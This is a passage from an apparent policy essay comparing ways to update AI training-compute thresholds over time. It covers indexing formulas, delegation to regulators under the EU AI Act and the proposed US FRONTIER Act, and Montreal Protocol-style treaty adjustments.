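A formula might raise the threshold score by 14 points each year, to keep up with the best score, which has risen at that rate since September 2024. But Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, the way the Celsius scale does. If so, adding 14 points could mean a small step in capability in one year and a large one in another. A fixed score avoids most of this problem, because it requires only that models with higher scores be more capable.

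Indexing to inflation, the obvious choice for a money threshold, would hardly move the $500 million revenue test in Anthropic's framework. At 3 per cent inflation, the threshold would reach about $530 million after two years, while a company with $60 million in AI revenue that tripled every year would reach $540 million. Few companies grow that fast, but the leading AI companies have. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimated that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026. An index of the whole AI industry's revenue would be a closer parallel to merger law. If the industry had grown as fast as those two companies, such an index would have raised the $500 million threshold to $1.75 billion by August.

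### When the trend breaks

Every formula with a preset rate assumes that the future will resemble the period used to estimate that rate, and in 2024 this assumption failed. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.35 units a year on their scale until April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. A drafter who extrapolated the trend in early 2024 would have assumed about half the pace that followed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

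Another break may have come in 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of the year than between 2022 and 2025. Capability measures showed no comparable change. A line indexed to loss would have diverged within months from one indexed to benchmark scores, even if the two had agreed for years.

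Growth in compute could also slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that the top laboratories have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they hold most of the chips, their growth will depend on total production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose a line starts at a fifth of the largest training run and rises fivefold a year, while the largest run grows only 2.5-fold. The line would double relative to the largest run each year and pass it in about two years and four months, after which the law would cover nobody.

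Defenders of indexing can answer by putting limits on the formula. A cap restricts how far the line may move in a year. With a threefold cap, a line of 10^26 could fall no lower than 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, even if the index implied a sixtyfold gain. But if the true gain were tenfold a year, the cap would leave the line 11 times too high after two years. A floor stops the line from falling below a stated number, however long the formula runs. This matters because Barnett expects that continued progress could eventually let a single consumer graphics chip train a dangerous model, and no compute threshold could work then. He proposes restricting research that improves efficiency, which in effect means holding *a* close to 1.

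In its July 2025 proposal on bank regulation, the FDIC planned never to lower a threshold when prices fell. An equivalent rule for AI would let the threshold move in only one direction, so that a noisy estimate could not bring companies under the law one year and release them the next.

A fallback review suspends the formula when the index moves outside an expected range, and returns the decision to people. Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect such a break. In simulations where the speed of progress suddenly doubled, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations where nothing had changed. That error rate is tolerable if an alarm only starts a review, but would be unacceptable if each alarm moved the line automatically. However, the review brings back the delay and lobbying that the formula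 was supposed to avoid, and does so when the stakes are highest.

### Who computes the index

The FTC can apply its formula mechanically because government statisticians already calculate GNP for many other purposes. No public agency produces an equivalent figure for algorithmic progress. Google DeepMind, which any frontier threshold would cover, paid for the study by Ho and colleagues, and two of its five authors worked there. These ties are no reason to doubt the estimate, and the authors published their code, but competitors would certainly bring them up if the estimate had the force of law.

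The companies have better data than outsiders do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they measure their own algorithmic progress every few months and urges them to publish the results. A law could require them to publish, but they would then have a reason to skew the numbers.

Even honest analysts would have to make choices that move the line. In the method of Ho and colleagues, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight, though the questions stay the same. The definition of training compute matters more. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and can reach similar capability with a small fraction of the compute. Epoch AI cites an early language model, DistilBERT, that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the compute.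 If the teacher's training does not count, distillation looks like an enormous gain in efficiency, and a line that falls as efficiency improves would drop to match. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want developers to count the teacher's compute too, unless the teacher is an openly available model. An indexed law would need to count compute the same way for the index as for the companies, or the line would move at a rate that did not match the compute it measured.

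Legislators could write the benchmarks, the code and the counting rule into the statute, and anyone could then rerun the calculation to check the result. But most benchmarks stop distinguishing the best models from the rest within a few years, and sometimes within months. They then have to be replaced, and whoever chooses the replacements can move the line. Casper and colleagues accept this, and recommend that government offices or standards bodies revisit both the thresholds and the accounting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

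## The case for letting a regulator revise the line

An indexed law still needs people to choose new benchmarks and to step in when a trend breaks. Supporters of a delegated threshold would let those people set the number itself.

Supporters of delegation mainly argue that a regulator can use evidence that nobody expected when legislators wrote the law, whereas a formula responds only to the variables its drafters included. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train would not have changed a threshold indexed to the size of the largest training runs. A regulator could have asked Anthropic how it achieved this, asked its competitors the same question, and proposed a new threshold within months.

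In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), outside experts writing for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared three ways of updating the EU's threshold. A threshold tied to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size, would adjust by itself. But they thought it would make planning difficult, tempt leading laboratories to disclose figures strategically, and fail to account for gains in algorithmic efficiency. Reviews on fixed dates leave time for consultation, but companies can schedule their development around them. Erben and colleagues leaned towards the third option, a permanent body that assesses the threshold continuously, because its staff would build up expertise that an occasional committee lacks.

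They acknowledged that companies might then face assessments they had not planned for. To reduce this risk, they suggested that the regulator publish a non-binding forecast of the threshold. Training runs usually take two to six months, so a developer could check a planned run against the forecast before starting. They also wanted a formal review twice a year, with an earlier one possible after a breakthrough.

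### How the EU's threshold can move

The EU's AI Act already contains most of these mechanisms. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is classed as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. It therefore treats compute as evidence of capability, and a developer can contest the presumption.

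Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer estimates its compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. The developer may also argue, using benchmark results or forecasts, that the model will not match the most advanced ones. It must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. It cannot win an exemption by promising safety measures, because the Commission regards those as a way to manage the risk rather than proof that there is none.

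The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute or estimated cost of training. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the annex also lists benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

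These decisions let the Commission correct the threshold's mistakes one model at a time. A formula cannot do that, and in practice neither can a legislature. If a small model turns out to be unusually dangerous, the Commission can cover it without lowering the line for every other developer.

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks or indicators when necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a binding rule by which the Commission changes non-essential parts of an EU law.

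*Article 97*, also in the European Commission's edition, requires the Commission to consult experts from every member state before it adopts an act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either one stops the act. If both say early that they will not object, it can take effect sooner. A new threshold could therefore apply three to six months after the Commission adopts it, although the Commission would need time before that to draft it and consult.

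The delegation began on 1 August 2024 and lasts five years. It renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time, though existing delegated acts stay in force. Elected politicians can also veto each change. But they do not have to vote for a new threshold, so it could take effect without a majority in either institution having supported it.

The Act does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. Article 51(3) gives algorithmic improvements and greater hardware efficiency as examples of reasons to revise it, but the first is a reason to lower it and the second a reason to raise it. A phrase such as "the state of the art" gives the Commission a purpose for revising the threshold, but leaves officials to settle much of the argument between Belfield's rising threshold and Barnett's falling one.

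### What the Commission may not decide

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union limits what legislators can delegate. They can let the Commission supplement or amend only the non-essential elements of a law, and the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. The EU's Court of Justice treats an element as essential if settling it requires political choices that belong to the legislature. In 2012, in a case about an older kind of delegated power, the court annulled rules for patrolling the EU's sea borders because they let border guards board ships and apprehend people. It held that only the legislature could grant such powers.

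A change from 10^25 to 10^26 would probably be lawful, since Article 51 expressly allows the Commission to amend that number and states why it may do so. A very large change would be more doubtful. The Commission's guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a language model is general-purpose. If the Commission lowered the systemic-risk threshold to the same figure, almost every general-purpose model would carry the heavier duties, which would merge the two classes that legislators created. Replacing the compute presumption with a different test, or adding new duties for models above the line, would also be hard to describe as a non-essential amendment.

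This limit protects consent, but it means delegation works best for modest corrections. If training compute became useless as a measure, the Commission could add benchmarks and designate individual models, but a complete redesign would have to go back to Parliament and the Council.

### Two years at 10^25

On 27 July 2026, almost two years after the AI Act entered into force, the threshold in Article 51 was still 10^25. Governments had been asking the Commission to change it for much of that time. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, reported that the French government wanted a new threshold by 2 August 2025, when the duties for model developers would begin. The same French document called for a pause in new legislation. France was relying on the main advantage of a delegated power, which is that a regulator can change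 the number without new legislation.

The Commission published its guidelines that July and left the threshold unchanged. Guidelines are not binding and cannot amend the Act. According to two footnotes, the existing triggers for notification apply "in the absence of a delegated act".

Later that month, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief national governments in September on its plans to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption.

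The Commission also had technical advice from six studies by outside experts, which the JRC had obtained and the Commission announced in October 2025 (European Commission, 2025). Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26, arguing that 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They thought compute was most useful for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. A companion study by Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed a way to assess high-impact capabilities with benchmarks. An expert group would oversee the choice of benchmarks, and the method would need updating every six months.

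By February 2026, the Commission had decided which of the Act's secondary rules to work on that year. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document gave low priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold as still a priority. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, despite requests from experts and governments. Tens of models were expected to pass it in the following months.

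The European Parliament and Council of the EU then amended the AI Act themselves through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems and prohibited systems that generate non-consensual intimate material, among other changes, and it entered into force on 27 July. The legislators also added new delegated powers to Article 97 but left the threshold in Article 51 unchanged. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, so the full legislative procedure took about eight months. The delegated procedure was supposed to be faster, but it had not produced a new threshold over a longer period.

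The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began six days later. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Epoch AI's incomplete list already had 33 models at or above the threshold, about one for each member of the unit. Erben and colleagues had warned about this and wanted the threshold to reflect how many models the regulator could examine. Their forecasts of how many models would be above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 were extremely uncertain, with intervals ranging from 25 to 2,007.

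A regulator knows its own workload better than a legislature does. But if it raises the threshold because it is short of staff, the change has little to do with whether the exempted models are safe. Hiring more evaluators would solve the same problem without exempting any models.

The delay may also have done less harm than it seemed to at the time. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 in 2025, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen below it. The Commission could have designated them individually, but it had given low priority to the criteria for doing so. Erben and colleagues based their advice partly on the view that training compute was growing faster than algorithmic efficiency. They noted that the measurements were uncertain, and that faster algorithmic progress could require a lower threshold. A regulator that followed the best advice available in 2025 might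 therefore have had to reverse itself a year later. This is a good reason to review thresholds often, and to doubt that an expert revision always improves on the number it replaces.

### Delegation in the United States

The United States let an official update a compute threshold before the EU did. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That figure applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions for reporting, which the Secretary was then supposed to update regularly.

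In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule that kept the figure of 10^26. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, so the temporary number lasted the entire time the order was in force, almost fifteen months. The power to revise the number was also fragile, because it came from a presidential order that the next president could revoke.

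A power written into a statute would be harder to remove. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other House members on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

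The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Its heavier duties apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The heaviest apply above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Under the bill's text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise any of these numbers but not lower them.

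The Under Secretary would have to choose the level that best covers the models and developers that pose catastrophic risk while leaving out the rest. The bill lists factors to consider, including algorithmic and hardware efficiency, training costs and inflation. Any increase would require public notice and comment, and could take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule is published.

The upward-only rule would appeal to companies because no official could extend the law to a developer that Congress had left out. Any change could only relieve a company of duties, so companies would hardly need to plan for one. But the rule conflicts with the bill's own criteria. If algorithmic progress made models below 10^26 dangerous, the criteria would call for a lower threshold, which the Under Secretary would have no power to set.

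The gap would extend to emergencies, because the bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk only if it meets the definition of a frontier model, which depends on the compute threshold. The bill has no equivalent of the EU's power to designate a dangerous model below the threshold, so each time the Under Secretary raised the threshold, the emergency power would exclude more models. States might not be able to fill the gap, because the bill would stop them from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks from frontier AI.

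### What American courts allow

The American counterpart to Article 290 is the non-delegation doctrine, which prevents Congress from giving away its power to legislate. In practice the Supreme Court asks whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" for officials to follow. The phrase comes from *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), in which the Court upheld a law that let the president adjust tariffs to equalise the costs of production at home and abroad. An official who adjusts a compute threshold for a stated purpose would be doing something similar.

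The test has been easy to pass. The Court struck down statutes for lacking such a principle only in 1935, and in 2025 it rejected a challenge to how a federal agency raises money for telephone and internet subsidies. But several justices would like a stricter test. Under one, a law that let an official regulate whatever AI models seemed dangerous would be more likely to be struck down than the FRONTIER Act, which states a purpose, lists factors and allows the line to move in only one direction.

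*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) bears mainly on how Congress words a regulator's power to revise the threshold. For forty years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ruled that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. If Congress regulated "frontier models" without defining them, and the Commerce Department read the term to include every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a court could adopt a narrower reading.

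The ruling still allows Congress to give an agency discretion explicitly. Courts then check whether the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned properly. A clause that specifies the threshold, who may change it and by what criteria is therefore much safer than a vague definition that an agency must stretch. The ruling would also make it hard for the Under Secretary to get round the ban on lowering the threshold. For example, counting the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher would bring more models above 10^26 without changing the number, but a court would decide for itself whether the bill's definition of computing power allowed that.

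### Making the regulator decide

The European and American records support the objection that a regulator with the power to revise a threshold may not use it. If officials raise the threshold, they take the blame for any accident involving a model they exempted, and if they lower it, the newly covered companies will complain. Leaving it alone attracts less attention, even when that is the worse choice.

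Legislators can make it harder for a regulator to do nothing by setting a deadline. The Omnibus, for example, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 on how the AI Act's high-risk rules overlap with certain product laws. Article 51(3) sets no deadline and requires a change only "when necessary". LexisNexis points out that the Commission can choose when to adopt secondary rules if the law does not specify a date.

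An earlier dispute over chemicals shows what a legal deadline can achieve. A 2012 EU regulation on biocides required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 13 December 2013 with criteria for identifying substances that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline and argued that it first had to assess the effects of the possible criteria. Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. The deadline gave Sweden a case it could win, but the Commission didn't adopt the criteria until September 2017, almost four years late. A government that sued over the AI threshold would have a weaker case, because it would first have to prove that a change was necessary while experts disagreed about whether the number should rise or fall.

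A duty to give reasons puts a different kind of pressure on officials. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review the thresholds at least every two years, decide whether an increase is warranted, and publish the decision and its basis. Companies, researchers and members of Congress could then examine even a decision to leave a threshold unchanged. American courts can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, so someone with standing could sue over a missed review, but a court could not choose the new threshold.

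But at Epoch AI's estimated growth rate, the largest training runs would become 25 times larger in the two years between reviews. The Under Secretary would also have to consider only whether to raise the thresholds, and so could comply fully without considering whether dangerous models had fallen below them. Erben and colleagues proposed twice-yearly reviews that would cover both raising and lowering the thresholds, based on the number of models covered, recent gains in capability and evidence about algorithmic efficiency.

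In a stronger version, the threshold could move automatically, by a preset formula and within a cap, if the regulator had not published a decision by the required date. Officials could still keep the old number, but they would have to say so and defend it. Legislators would need to decide in advance whether the automatic change raised or lowered the threshold, a choice that the EU's legislators left to the Commission.

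## The case for treaty adjustments that bind without new ratification

The European Commission can revise a threshold only for the EU. When states share a limit by treaty, they normally change it by amendment, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Ratification is slow, and when the treaty prohibits dangerous AI, states also gain by delaying. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and most of its parties ratify an amendment that lowers the limit to 10^25. A state that has not ratified can still train a model with ten times the compute allowed to those that have. Every government therefore has a reason to let the others ratify first, and the old limit stays in force longest in the countries that most want to train above the new one.

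A few treaties avoid this through adjustments, which are changes to certain numbers that the parties adopt by a decision binding all of them. The best known is the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), which limits the production and consumption of those substances.

At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol used an adjustment to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered and an amendment to add new ones. The adjustment took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The amendment took effect in 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007) reported 186 ratifications in September 2007, so five of the 191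 parties had still not ratified the amendment after seventeen years.

The comparison slightly overstates the adjustment's advantage, because the amendment required more of governments, including a fund to pay developing countries' costs. But governments treated the two differently. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991) records that, of the changes made in London, "only the amendment needs to be approved".

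### How an adjustment works

Article 2(9) of the Protocol sets out the procedure. In practice, the parties propose adjustments, as Brazil and Argentina did jointly in 2007, though the article does not specify who may do so. The treaty's secretariat must send each proposal to every party at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.

The parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote as a last resort. The proposal then needs the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed countries among those voting. If 100 developing and 40 developed countries voted, the developing countries could reach two-thirds by themselves, but the proposal would still need 21 votes from the developed countries.

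Until the London Amendment changed the voting rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. That rule favoured the biggest users, while the present one stops either group of countries from overriding the other. The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so they have never had to apply either rule. The possibility of a vote still matters, since a government that knows it can be outvoted has more reason to negotiate.

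The UN Secretary-General then notifies all parties of the decision, which takes effect six months later unless the parties have chosen another date. Most of the changes in *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995) took effect on 5 August 1996, but the parties chose 1 January 1997 for a change concerning the pesticide methyl bromide. An adjustment binds every party, including any that voted against it. A government that cannot accept the new limit can only withdraw from the treaty, so an adjustment rests less firmly on its consent than an ordinary amendment would.

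### What still needs an amendment

An adjustment can change how much of a listed chemical the parties may produce or consume, and by when. It can also change the figure that converts a tonne of each chemical into a common measure of harm. In 1995, the parties lowered this figure for methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. Adding a chemical to the list or removing one requires an amendment, which each state must ratify.

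Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, were not on the Protocol's list, so limiting them required an amendment that each party had to ratify. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. By 2016, consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year, mostly because companies were using HFCs to replace chemicals that the Protocol was eliminating, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The parties negotiated for seven years before they adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The other 22 still have no HFC limits under the treaty.

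Now that HFCs are on the list, the parties can tighten HFC limits by adjustment, but only for states that have ratified the Kigali Amendment. Adjustment is quicker than ratification but still depends on it, because a state must agree that the treaty covers a chemical before others can change how much of it the state may use.

Slow amendments can still succeed. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). All parties eventually ratified every earlier amendment, although this took until 2014, 24 years after the London meeting, according to the Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline*. A few absent states did little harm in the meantime, because damage to the ozone layer or the climate depends on the total that all countries emit. But if one AI model could cause a catastrophe, a single state outside a new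 limit could defeat the limit's purpose.

### Seven rounds of adjustments

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists 14 texts that the parties adopted at seven meetings. CFCs were the main refrigerants and aerosol gases of the time, halons were used in fire extinguishers, and HCFCs were less harmful temporary substitutes for CFCs.

| Meeting | In force | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
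| London, June 1990 | March 1991 | CFCs and halons to zero by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 | CFCs to zero by 1996, halons by 1994 |
| Vienna, December 1995 | August 1996 and January 1997 | Methyl bromide to zero by 2010; HCFCs to zero in developing countries by 2040 |
| Montreal, September 1997 | 1998 | Methyl bromide to zero by 2005, or 2015 in developing countries |
| Beijing, December 1999 | July 2000 | Tighter limits on what producers may make for developing countries' basic needs |
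| Montreal, September 2007 | 2008 | HCFCs to zero by 2020 instead of 2030, or 2030 instead of 2040 in developing countries |
| Quito, November 2018 | June 2019 | Some additional uses of HCFCs allowed until 2030 |

In five years, adjustments turned a partial cut in CFCs into a near-total ban for developed countries, and no parliament had to ratify them. The 1987 treaty required these countries to cut CFCs by only half by about the end of the century. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London* (1990) replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000 and scheduled a review for 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen* (1992) then brought the date forward to 1996, with exceptions for essential uses and for supplying developing countries. Adjustments also sped up the phase-out of methyl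 bromide. The Vienna meeting set a date of 2010 for developed countries, and two years later *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* (1997) moved it to 2005.

Most adjustments tightened the rules, but the same procedure can also loosen them. An expert panel reported in 2018 that some countries still needed HCFCs for servicing fire-protection equipment and a few other specialised uses. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2*, the parties cited that report and allowed those uses.

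Expert assessments come before every adjustment. Under Article 6, the parties must review the control measures at least every four years. At least a year before each review, they convene panels of scientists, engineers and economists, which report within a year of being convened. Many of these experts have come from the industries concerned, so their independence is open to question, but they only advise the parties, who make the decisions.

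The scientific case made the 2007 adjustment possible, but the parties still had to negotiate after the experts had reported. The technology panel recommended a faster phase-out of HCFCs. China replied that alternatives were lacking, India wanted technology on fair terms, and Brazil said that a faster phase-out would depend on enough funding. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*, the parties agreed to bring both groups' final dates forward by ten years. They also agreed that funding for developing countries would be "stable and sufficient" to cover their agreed extra costs, which helped to secure the adjustment.

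The adjustment procedure removes the delay of ratification but not the delay of reaching agreement. In 2005 the parties put off a European proposal to adjust developing countries' schedule for methyl bromide. They adopted no adjustments for almost eight years after 1999, and none for eleven years after 2007. Once the parties had agreed, changes usually took effect within about seven to ten months. The exception was the 1995 change on methyl bromide, which the parties chose to delay and which took almost thirteen months.

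### Silence, objection and opting out

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, avoids ratification through tacit acceptance, under which a change binds every party that does not object by a deadline. Governments had adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on ship safety, but none had taken effect by the time they replaced the convention in 1974, because too few states had sent in their acceptances. The new Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) introduced tacit acceptance. A change now fails only if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.

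The Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment. Its parties can add a chemical to the annexes after a scientific committee has reviewed it, and any party can opt out within a year. A state can also declare when it joins that no such change will bind it until it ratifies the change, as China did. The parties added nine chemicals in 2009, and these additions bound most parties from August 2010 but China only from March 2014.

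The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a simplified procedure for administrative and technical changes to its annexes, including the lists of chemicals subject to inspection. The executive council makes a recommendation, which all parties accept unless one objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the question goes to a conference of all the parties. In October 2018, after an attack with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury that March, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed listing two families of such agents. The conference agreed in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, about twenty months after the proposal.

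| Procedure | Who decides | Can a party opt out? | How long a change takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Meeting of the parties, by consensus or double majority | No | Six months' notice, then usually about seven to ten months |
| IMO tacit acceptance (SOLAS) | Safety committee open to all parties, by two-thirds vote | Yes, by objecting before the deadline | At least 18 months after adoption |
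| Stockholm Convention annexes | Conference of the parties, by consensus or three-quarters vote | Yes, within a year, or by a declaration on joining | One year after notification, usually following several years of scientific review |
| Chemical Weapons Convention annexes | Executive council; the conference if any party objects | No | About a year if nobody objects, longer if someone does |

Opt-outs make it easier for states to join, and they do little damage in shipping, because a ship that ignores the new safety rules may have trouble in other countries' ports. A limit on AI training has no similar check, because a state could opt out, train the prohibited model at home and benefit from it there. The states with the largest computing facilities would have the strongest reason to do so, and they are the ones the treaty most needs to bind. The Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention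 are therefore better models for a red line than the other two.

### Why adjustments worked for ozone

Adjustments worked for ozone partly because the chemicals were easy to count. Each party reports its annual production, imports and exports of every listed chemical, and a tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever makes it. Training compute can also be counted, but developers usually keep it secret, and the same 10^25 operations produce a more capable model each year. The parties to an AI treaty could probably count chips and large data centres, but would find it harder to agree how much danger a given amount of compute represented.

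AI most resembles the ozone case in having few producers. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. Likewise, a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, train the most advanced AI models, using chips from even fewer manufacturers. This advantage could shrink as algorithmic progress lets more developers catch up.

Substitutes are a greater difficulty. Refrigerators work about as well with a different gas, so a ban on CFCs took little away from refrigerator owners. Less capable or more specialised AI systems can replace a prohibited model for some purposes, but the capability that makes a model dangerous is often also what makes it valuable.

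The ozone treaty's fund pays the agreed extra costs that developing countries incur in complying. In November 2026 an expert panel put the fund's needs for 2027 to 2029 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, as allAfrica reported. The parties approved $695 million, little more than half the lower figure, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). A fund of that size could not compensate OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined annualised revenue is $105 billion, or their government for stopping. It might persuade countries without frontier developers to accept inspections of their data centres, especially if it also gave them access to approved AI systems.

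The parties to the ozone treaty also agreed on the direction of change. After 1990 they argued mainly about how soon CFCs should reach zero, a conspicuous stopping place of the kind Schelling described. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects the parties to an AI treaty to want a compute limit that rises in stages as safety research makes development less risky. But algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the limit. If safety research and algorithms both advanced in the same year, a meeting might have to decide whether better safety techniques outweighed better training methods. Billions of dollars would depend on the answer, and the parties would have no agreed way to measure the improvement in safety.

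Finke also contrasts the speed of AI development with the slow, roughly linear depletion of the ozone layer. A typical ozone adjustment takes about 14 months from notice to entry into force. If methods become six times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall about eightfold in that time, to roughly 1.2 × 10^25, just to stop the same models. According to Finke, the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took around four months, so a developer could build one and finish a training run before the new limit applied.

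### A power over one number

Several of these differences matter less if the power to make adjustments is very narrow. The parties could allow adjustments only to the compute limit and require amendments for everything else, including new prohibitions, inspection rules and any replacement for compute as the measure. A government would then know exactly what other states could change without its ratification.

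The treaty could also allow adjustments only to lower the limit, by no more than a factor of three a year and never below a stated floor. The parties would then not have to weigh safety research against algorithmic progress at every meeting. Raising the limit would need an amendment. This is the opposite of the FRONTIER Act's upward-only rule, and it suits a prohibition better because setting the limit too high may cause irreversible harm. Some governments would object that too low a limit is also harmful, and might refuse to join unless adjustments could also raise it. Finke would have a new organisation propose conditions for relaxing the limit, subject to the parties' agreement, partly because the organisation alone might choose conditions that were too lax or too strict.

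The procedure can also be much faster. The ozone treaty's six-month periods gave factories time to change their equipment, but a company needs less time to cancel a training run it has not started. If decisions required 30 days' notice and took effect 60 days later, methods would improve by a factor of about 1.6 in the meantime instead of eight. The parties would have to meet more often than the ozone parties do, or leave delegates with authority to vote between meetings. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes at least one meeting a year to review the limit. Yearly meetings would be too slow unless each decision also covered the months until the next.

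The London adjustment set cuts in CFCs for 1995, 1997 and 2000 in one decision, together with an early review. The parties to an AI treaty could likewise adopt a schedule of falling limits for the next two years and revise it at each meeting. If they deadlocked, the schedule would continue, much as an indexed threshold would.

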